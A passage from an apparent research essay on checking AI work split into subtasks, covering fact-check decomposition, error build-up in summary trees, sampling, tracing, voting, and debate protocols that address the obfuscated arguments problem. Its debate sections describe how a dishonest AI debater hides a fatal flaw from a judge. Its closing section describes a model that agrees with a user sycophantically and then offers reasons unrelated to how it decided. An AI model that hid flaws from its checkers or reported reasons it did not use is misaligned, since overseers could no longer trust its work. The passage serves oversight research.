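Results from practice are mixed. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) analysed the effect of splitting because some earlier studies had reported that it made fact-checking better and others that it made fact-checking worse. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had inconsistent effects on specialised checkers, while making the checks two to four times as expensive.

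Two studies of claims about numbers reached opposite conclusions about splitting claims into subquestions. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting raised F1, averaged over the possible verdicts, by 31.6%. It particularly helped with comparisons, where a checker has to establish each quantity before comparing them. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made the verdicts worse. Some subquestions concerned side issues and distracted the model's reasoning. The system also already made several attempts at each claim, and these covered the claim's different aspects without splitting it.

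How well a subclaim can be judged depends partly on the evidence supplied with it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims into subclaims raised F1 by about 0.06 when each subclaim came with evidence that addressed it specifically. When every subclaim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on the same dataset and lowered F1 by about 0.07 on another.

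Working in isolation can also reduce accuracy. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model answered questions by first answering subquestions. Its accuracy averaged 85.6% when it answered all the subquestions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a new one. Using separate contexts also required more calls to the model, so isolation may not account for the whole drop.

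### Claims in long research reports

AI agents now write research reports that combine many papers and can contain hundreds of claims. A common check compares each claim with the source it cites. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, has a model score each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. This check doesn't cover claims without a citation, and a claim that passes it can still be false if the source is wrong.

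*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PhD-level specialists could check such reports against the wider literature. Each specialist posed questions in a field where they had published, then checked the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers knew the correct verdict for 143 of the claims, 120 of which contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Rejecting every one would have scored 84%, so they must have missed many of the errors.

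Specialists did better when they had a definite objection to assess, like an alleged flaw in a proof. In a second stage, AI agents checked the same claims and had to present evidence whenever they disagreed with the current verdict. The specialist then decided which side had the better case. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, 90.9% of the verdicts on the known claims were right. In the first round, correct agents led specialists to fix 22.4% of the verdicts, and wrong agents misled them on 2.8%. Another 11.2% stayed wrong because the specialist and the agent were both wrong.

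Huang and colleagues then used the revised verdicts to compare automatic checkers on 621 claims.

| Checker | Model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Four checkers that rely on short search results | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% to 58.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have done at least as well as the first four checkers. Those checkers often rejected true claims because no short passage confirmed them. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim, then searches for documents and asks detailed questions about each one. It judges complete sentences to avoid errors from splitting them further.

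DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated. Two versions of it were among the agents whose objections shaped the verdicts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that revising verdicts this way can favour the habits of the agents involved. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together reduced this to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

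### When a local judgment is reliable

A judge can assess a piece on its own if the piece states its premises. These include the conditions attached to a number, the meaning of each name or pronoun, and any earlier result that the piece relies on. If a premise is the answer to another subtask, the verdict depends on that answer being correct. For example, a judge in Ought's experiment who approved a main claim was saying only that it followed if the subclaims were true.

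The judge also needs the relevant evidence, including evidence against the piece, and this may be much longer than the piece. PerplexityAI claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Min and colleagues rejected the claim because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other, which no single quotation could have shown. Looking in too few places can also make a judge reject a true claim. Annotators rejected a true statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for a newspaper because the fact appeared on the newspaper's page but not on his.

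Finally, the judge has to recognise when information is missing and be allowed to withhold a verdict. *CompareDR* (2026), which compares research reports, instructs its automatic judge to preserve every condition, date and denominator, and not to supply missing premises. The judge can answer that the material is insufficient, and it must not treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

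A judge given such instructions may still miss the gap. Ought's participants could give any probability, but they still tended to believe claims that lacked evidence. One way to test a judge is to remove a necessary condition from some pieces and mix them in with the rest, much as Huang and colleagues hid claims with known errors among the real ones. To pass, a judge would have to ask whose food waste fell by 30% before accepting or rejecting the claim.

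## From checked pieces to a verdict on the whole

We can infer little about the whole task from a correct judgment on one subtask. In a tree of subtasks, the answer at the root is guaranteed to be right if every leaf is right, every step that combines answers is right, and the subtasks together cover the whole task.

The last condition can fail even when every worker answers correctly. Suppose someone wants the second-smallest of the numbers 3, 8, 9, 5, 6 and 7, and splits the list in half. One worker reports that the second-smallest number in the first half is 8, and another reports 6 for the second half. The answer is 5, which neither of them reported, so nobody can get it by combining their answers. The split works if each worker instead reports the two smallest numbers in their half.

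Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, tested language models on this task, using a planning model that rewrote the workers' instructions in this way. They separate the three sources of failure with a formula:

final score / ideal score = split × combining × pieces.

The "split" factor is the best score anyone could reach from perfect answers to the pieces, as a share of the ideal score. "Combining" is the share of that best score that the actual combining model reaches when given perfect answers. "Pieces" is the share of the combining model's score that remains when it gets the workers' real answers instead. If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system reaches their product, about 68% of the ideal score. Better workers can raise only the last factor, and even with perfect combining, this split limits the score to 90% of the ideal.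 An auditor can rarely calculate the factors, because she would need the perfect answer to every piece.

### How an error reaches the top

An average tree in the book-summarising system has 224 nodes: about 200 leaves, 20 nodes at height 1, 3 at height 2 and the root. Take the leaf summary that has the brother poisoning the duke, and suppose every summary above it repeats the mistake. Because labelers judge each summary only against its direct input, their verdicts would be:

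| Summary | What the judge compares it with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | The passage, in which the duke is the poisoner | Wrong |
| Height 1 | Leaf summaries, one of which names the brother | Right |
| Height 2 | Height-1 summaries, one of which names the brother | Right |
| Root | Height-2 summaries, one of which names the brother | Right |

The final summary could name the wrong murderer even if all 24 composition tasks in the tree pass, because only the leaf checks compare anything with the book.

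A leaf check can also fail if the passage is misleading on its own, as with the request for a dance that looked like a marriage proposal. All 224 verdicts could then be favourable and the final summary still wrong. The guarantee holds only if each leaf summary is right about the book, and a judge who sees only the passage can't always tell whether it is.

### How small error rates add up

A node is sound if its summary is right given its input. If each of the 224 nodes is sound with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all are sound is 0.99²²⁴, or about 10.5%.

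| Chance that a node is sound | Average number of faulty nodes | Chance that all 224 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.2 | 0.001% |
| 99% | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 79.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 97.8% |

For a 95% chance of a flawless tree, the model could afford only about one faulty summary in 4,400.

The calculation depends heavily on errors at different nodes being independent. A model might misidentify the narrator at the start of one book in a hundred, get every summary of that book wrong, and make no mistakes in the other 99. Each node would then be sound 99% of the time, and so would the whole tree. Another model could have the same average error rate but make two or three mistakes in every book, and so never produce a flawless tree.

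Errors in the book system probably cluster somewhat, because the model reads its earlier summaries as background and can repeat their mistakes, and because some books are harder than others. Clustering would raise the share of flawless trees above 10.5%, but the average rate alone doesn't show by how much.

In *FABLES*, every claim was accurate in five of the 130 summaries. If each summary had contained 24 claims, the average, and errors had occurred independently at each model's average rate, about three summaries would have been fully accurate. The comparison is rough, and the difference is too small to show whether false claims cluster.

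Errors also differ in how much they matter. Each level drops most of the detail below it, so a mistake about the colour of a hat will almost certainly disappear before the final summary. A mistake about who committed the murder is much more likely to survive, since the model is supposed to keep what is important. The chance of a good final summary may therefore be much higher than 10.5%, which is the chance of a tree with no errors. But one serious error is enough to spoil a summary, and no later step can remove an error made at the root.

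A model also makes mistakes when it summarises the book in one pass, so these figures don't mean that it should work that way. Xu and colleagues show that splitting the text must work better beyond some length if a single model's losses grow faster than the length of the text and each chunk adds only a limited loss. In their tests, most models looked up entries less accurately as the text grew, and their accuracy fell quickly beyond tens of thousands of tokens. The models dated from 2024, so splitting may now start to help only at much greater lengths.

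### What it costs to check everything

From the timings that Wu and colleagues reported, 4 minutes is a reasonable estimate for reading a passage and judging its summary. At that rate, checking all 200 leaves would take 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, which is roughly as long as reading the book.

The tree does let people share the work. Twenty checkers could get through the leaves in 40 minutes without any of them needing to know the whole story, though the work would still take 13 hours of their combined time.

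At the same speed, checking the 24 composition tasks takes only 96 minutes, but nobody looks at the book while checking them. Saving a lot of human time requires checking a sample, using automatic checkers, or following selected claims.

Automatic checkers can examine every node, but their errors also add up. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound summaries would raise about 11 false alarms in a flawless tree. If someone has to investigate each alarm, that takes another 45 minutes. The checker may also miss real faults, and nobody would investigate those.

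### What a sample can show

Suppose a share f of the nodes is faulty and someone checks k nodes at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of the nodes are faulty, 59 checks will find at least one fault with about 95% probability. They take just under 4 hours. If all 59 nodes pass, the checker can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the tree is faulty, but that could still mean up to 11 faulty nodes out of 224.

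Sampling is much worse at finding a rare fault. If only one node is faulty, checking 59 different nodes finds it about 26% of the time, since 59 is 26% of 224. The formula gives 23%, because it allows the checker to pick the same node twice. The exact figures for 59 different nodes are:

| Faulty nodes in the tree | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 79% |
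| 11 | 97% |

To find a single faulty node with 95% probability, she would have to check 213 of the 224, which takes over 14 hours.

These figures assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the share she can detect falls from 5% to 2.5%, and her chance of catching at least one fault in 59 checks is 78%. She would need 119 checks to get back to 95%.

She can improve on a purely random sample by choosing which tasks to check. With 59 checks, she could cover all 24 composition tasks and 35 leaves. She would then find any fault she can recognise above the leaves, including one at the root, which a random sample would usually skip. But she would find a single faulty leaf only 17.5% of the time.

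Sampling is better suited to measuring how often a system makes mistakes than to confirming that a particular summary is sound. If a company claims that 99% of its system's summaries are sound, an auditor can test that claim by checking nodes sampled from many books. But a reader can't use the result to determine whether the summary of a particular book names the right murderer.

### Following one claim down the tree

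A reader can check one claim without checking the whole tree. He compares the claim with the height-2 summaries to find the one it came from, looks for support in the height-1 summaries below that one, and continues down to a leaf summary and then the passage. This takes four checks, or about 16 minutes at 4 minutes each. Even if every summary is as long as allowed, he reads about 5,000 tokens, or 4% of a 120,000-token book.

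An error is also less likely along one path. If each node independently has a 99% chance of being sound, all four nodes on the path are sound 96% of the time.

Wu and colleagues recommend tracing for "relatively isolated" facts. A claim that links two events from different parts of the book may depend on two separate paths that meet only at the root, in which case tracing it takes seven checks. A claim about the whole book's theme may depend on most of the tree.

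Tracing saves little time if the reader wants to check everything in the summary. The 22 book summaries in *VeriTrail* contained 734 claims, or about 33 each. At 16 minutes per claim, tracing every claim in one summary would take almost 9 hours, though overlapping paths would reduce this. The result therefore depends on who chooses the claims, the reader or an opponent looking for a weak point.

*VeriTrail* describes a way to automate the search. For each claim, a language model selects relevant sentences, by identification number, from the summaries directly below the final one. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent evidence. The model then decides whether these sentences fully support the claim. If they do, the search continues below the summaries they came from. Otherwise, it continues below all the summaries just examined, in case the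 model overlooked something.

The method checks a claim against evidence from several nodes together. Suppose a report claims that a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One summary may mention the first purchase, another the second, and a third the company's strategy. It takes all three summaries to support the whole claim.

The model probably made the mistake at the point where support stops. In the poisoning example, the summaries would support the claim all the way down to the leaf summary, but the passage would not.

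The researchers compared two versions of the method with other automatic checks on the book summaries. One version rejected a claim the first time it lacked support, and the other rejected it only after it failed three times in a row.

| Method | Unsupported claims found | Rejected claims that were really unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, one failure | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Tracing, three failures | 70.8% | 75.6% |
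| 15 passages found by a search program | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| Whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole book, GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7% | 68.0% |

Searching further down before rejecting a claim prevented many false alarms but let more unsupported claims through. Tracing clearly did better than giving a model the whole book, but the comparison isn't quite fair because tracing used GPT-4o. Newer models may also handle whole books better. Even the more sensitive version of tracing missed about one unsupported claim in seven.

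Tracing can't reveal an omission because it starts from a summary's claims. A checker could instead start from a passage and follow its events upwards to see where they disappear. But a summary should leave out most events, so she would need to know the story to recognise an omission that matters.

### Voting on very small steps

Another approach is to make errors so rare that even a very long chain of steps is likely to be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

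A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will, on average, make its first error after about 100 moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore made every move a separate subtask. Each call gave the model, GPT-4.1 mini, the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call.

For every step, the system collected several answers and stopped when one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

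pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The assumption that wrong answers agree is the worst case, because scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

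Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. Voting would take far more computation if the subtasks were larger. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy per move, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts.

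The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers often contained confused, repetitive reasoning. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

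One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model had mistaken the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. Two competing wrong answers contained the same illegal move and differed only in the position they gave afterwards. They counted as separate candidates, so the votes for that move were split between them.

Several features of the puzzle made this success possible:

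- The prompt contained a strategy known to work, so the model didn't have to find a split, and the split was certain to cover the task.
- The previous move and the position of 20 disks were all the model needed to know about the earlier steps. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew.
- Every step had one right answer, and a program could count votes by looking for exact matches.
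- The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before choosing the model and the required lead.
- Errors rarely recurred on the same step. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both.

Composition was also trivial, since the solution is just the list of moves in order. The only one of the three conditions still in doubt was whether each step was right.

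Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question whether some important problems can't be split this finely. In a small further experiment, models also chose how to split multiplication problems, and other model calls voted on the splits and the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. But each multiplication problem has a single right answer, and reliable ways to split it are well known.

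If voting worked as well for the book tree, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance that all 224 nodes are sound from 10.5% to about 98%. But two good summaries of the same passage almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but the vote would then also depend on that model's judgment.

Voting also assumes that the right answer is the most common one. Yang and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a mistaken line of reasoning dominates. Suppose 60% of a model's summaries describe the request for a dance as a marriage proposal, because the passage suggests that when read alone. Requiring a lead of three votes would then select the wrong reading about 77% of the time, and a lead of five would select it about 88% of the time.

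## Flaws that no single step reveals

Voting and random sampling protect against accidental errors much better than against an author who gains from misleading the checker. Such an author needs only one fault and can put it where the checker is least likely to look. Training can create this incentive unintentionally, since it also rewards work that the checker approves by mistake.

### Searching the tree by debate

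In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving a second model an incentive to find the faults. Two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

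Suppose two models debate before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. All the possible arguments form a tree, and the debate follows only one path down it, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. If each model picks its strongest argument at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

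Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small version, a claimant says there are 26 primes below 100. There are 25, and the claimant has wrongly included 91, which is 7 × 13. In each round, the claimant gives separate counts for the two halves of the disputed range. These counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is too. A challenger points to a half whose count is wrong, and the next round deals only with that half.

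| Disputed range | Claimed primes | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks a few additions and whether 91 is prime. A trillion numbers would take only about 40 rounds. But in each round, the challenger has to know which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues proved that, when the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks one model's answer without a debate can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

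They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the judge got 88.9% right if the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer, the figure fell to 74.4%.

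Debate has an advantage over asking a person to choose the subquestions. Someone checking the summary of a detective novel doesn't know to ask about the muddy boot, but a challenger who has read the book does, and can win by mentioning it.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report tests of debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. To qualify, judges had to pass a short critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

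At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could question a copy of its opponent that hadn't seen the later part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of an earlier statement. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy.

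A dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied. They gave examples rather than a success rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is. This can happen because a person can learn that a claim is false without learning why an argument for it fails. For instance, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. If a dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor, at least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater would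 have to find a factor to say which, and that can be practically impossible.

A construction that Barnes and Christiano give in formal logic shows how certain each step can look. Suppose a claimant has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. It picks a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely, such as "the steel came from the north mill", and makes two claims:

1. The steel came from the north mill.
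2. If the steel came from the north mill, the bridge is safe.

Together, the two claims imply that the bridge is safe. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the second claim is false if the steel came from the north mill, and the first is false if it didn't. Exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

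The claimant can then split both claims in the same way, using new uncertain statements. However often it repeats this, exactly one claim at the bottom is false.

| Rounds of splitting | Claims at the bottom | False claims | Chance that a particular claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 99.9999% |

After ten rounds, the challenger can honestly say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being false. If the challenger disputes one at random, it will almost certainly lose. To have a 95% chance of finding the false claim, a judge would have to check 973 of the 1,024 claims.

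The individual probabilities are also little help in judging the conclusion. If errors in the 1,024 claims were independent, all the claims would be true about 37% of the time. Here they are never all true, because the claimant built the argument so that one must be false.

An honest argument can look much the same. Suppose another bridge really is safe, and showing this takes 1,024 correct steps. A dishonest challenger can say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

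The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had about 30 nodes each before the researchers had written out half of the tree. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. For example, an engineer may distrust a bridge design because of long experience but be unable to break that judgment into steps a layperson can check.

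The problem also affects iterated amplification, since a tree can include subquestions that the model can't answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Two proposed solutions build on the two conditions. One makes the claimant write out an argument that the challenger can search completely, and the other favours arguments that hold despite some errors.

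### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the following procedure in its simplest form:

1. The claimant writes out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, together with the earlier steps it uses.

The challenger can now check all 1,024 claims about the bridge and report the false one. This works only if a person could judge each claim from the material provided. If a claim is about which mill supplied the steel, the argument must include evidence that shows whether the claim is true.

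The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the models can predict how people would judge each step, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgments stays the same regardless of length.

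That result assumes that people always judge the same step the same way, but in practice they disagree. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. In the version for uncertain judgments, the claimant predicts what share of people would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the challenger disputes this, the researchers ask human raters, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

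A dishonest claimant can also exploit randomness, as Irving and colleagues noted in 2018, by choosing outcomes that are plausible one at a time but almost impossible together. If it reports that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, no single toss looks suspicious, but the chance of getting all heads is about 1 in 10³⁰.

To prevent this, both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1 for every step, without seeing each other's. The protocol adds the numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point, so neither debater can control the result alone. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. If the predicted probability of "yes" is 75%, any result up to 0.75 counts as "yes", so 0.3 does.

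Small errors in the probabilities can also accumulate. In an argument with 1,000 judgments, shifting each probability by 0.1 percentage points could, in the worst case, change the final answer completely. The guarantee therefore depends on a limit, K:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any judgment.

If K is 2, shifting every judgment by up to 1 percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than 2 points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Taken literally, the constants in the published protocol also require tens of millions of judgments of the disputed step even when K is 1, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

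The main limitation is that the argument has to be short enough to write out in full. A model that writes software would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also do not settle what happens if people give wrong answers to some kinds of question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on related methods, studies whether a single model can convince the judge without an opponent.

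### Estimating where the flaw might be

The second solution doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one model makes the argument and the other only estimates probabilities. The prover first answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

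1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol compares the earlier probability with the one that the new estimates imply. The prover gains points in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction, and loses them if it named the wrong one.
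4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

For example, suppose the estimator first gives a claim 90%, but its estimates for the subclaims imply 60%. If the prover marked 90% as too high, it gains 0.3 points times a weight that increases each round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new estimates. The prover can also get a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

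Now suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, so the main claim is false. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges it, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once. On average, it gains

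0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Hiding the flaw has earned the prover nothing, although the estimator never found it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average reward against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable in the sense explained below. Second, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn only about 80% as much as one that is always right. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments.

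The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and how much more depends mainly on how the prover splits its claims. The bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the correct answers, so developers can't run it and have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

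### When an argument is stable

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a limited effect on its conclusion. The protocol sets a number, ρ, and requires that

chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. This must hold at every split, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose the conclusion that most studies find a drug effective rests on twelve studies, eight of them favourable. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. In the worst case, exactly two of the eight are wrong every time, chosen at random. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. If each of these studies has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

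If the conclusion instead needs all twelve subclaims, ρ is 12, and the same 1% chance of error in each one allows up to a 12% chance of a wrong conclusion. The difference grows with every level of the tree. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 250,000 if ρ is 12.

Developers therefore have to keep ρ low, and the protocol rejects even correct arguments if they are more delicate than it allows. Mathematical proofs are often too delicate because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with software and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

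An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Objections and an experiment

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a shorter account of the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Barnes and others discussed with them. Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol didn't solve her original examples, in which the honest debater had a correct argument that the judge couldn't tell from a dishonest one. A judge could always have rejected both arguments, and the new protocol may do the same. Irving agreed with her assessment. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, questioned it and expected most people who knew about the problem to see the result as significant progress.

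The protocol's usefulness depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, under the original definition of stability, that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. For example, twelve drug studies that all use the same faulty data provide little more support than one.

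The guarantee also assumes that the two models have similar abilities. Irving said it would fail if the prover was much stronger or a very different model, because the prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't handle. The estimator should also be able to see the prover's reasoning or the material the prover works from, so that the prover can't hide a flaw it knows about.

The human judge is another weak point. If people reliably make the same mistake about some kind of claim, the prover can steer the debate toward those claims. The estimator then loses points whenever it gives the true probability. Irving called systematic human error a big issue that can make the underlying process unsafe before debate begins.

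In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with a version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, and larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's current strategy, as the theory recommends.

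Guan and Hou report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a reward favours honesty in theory, the usual training methods may never lead a model to be honest.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the protocol itself. A model this small may be unable to split a question usefully, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The researchers also trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims instead of on the points it won or lost. They argue that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, but a test with more capable models and the original scoring would be more informative.

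Irving thought that experiments since 2018 had generally been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats some other method by a statistically significant margin. Debate can do that and still miss the flaws that a determined opponent would use.

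### What a checker needs besides the parts

A dishonest debater can combine correct claims to give a misleading impression, as happened in some of the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer to the main question was better, given all the answers so far. The honest debater could then dispute what the claims implied without calling any of them false.

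Parts that each look harmless can also combine into a harmful whole, so a checker can approve every part without having judged the purpose they serve. To judge that purpose, the checker needs to see the overall goal.

If the work is too large for the person checking it to take in, she needs an opponent that can examine more of it and is rewarded for finding faults. She also has to know whether the opponent would notice a fault if there were one. If the opponent reports no faults, that is strong evidence for the work when the claimant has written out every step, but very weak evidence when the argument depends on the factors of a huge number, which the opponent may be unable to find.

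When nobody could be expected to find the fault, she can limit how much the conclusion depends on any one step. For the bridge, she could reject the chain of 1,024 claims and ask for a load test, an inspection of the welds and a separate structural calculation. If she accepts the bridge only when at least two of the three clearly support its safety, a single misleading result can't get an unsafe bridge approved.

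## Whether the recorded subtasks produced the answer

A checker can approve every step of an argument that played no part in how the model reached its conclusion. Suppose an engineer tells a model that he thinks a bridge is safe and asks for its view. The model may agree because he said so, then list a load test, a weld inspection and a structural calculation as its reasons.

If she has checked all three reasons and together they show that the bridge is safe, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at them. But it matters if she has checked only some of them or wants to know how the model will judge the next bridge. A model that always agrees with the engineer will approve an unsafe bridge when he likes it.

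Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Whether we can expect it to be faithful depends on how the system produced the record.

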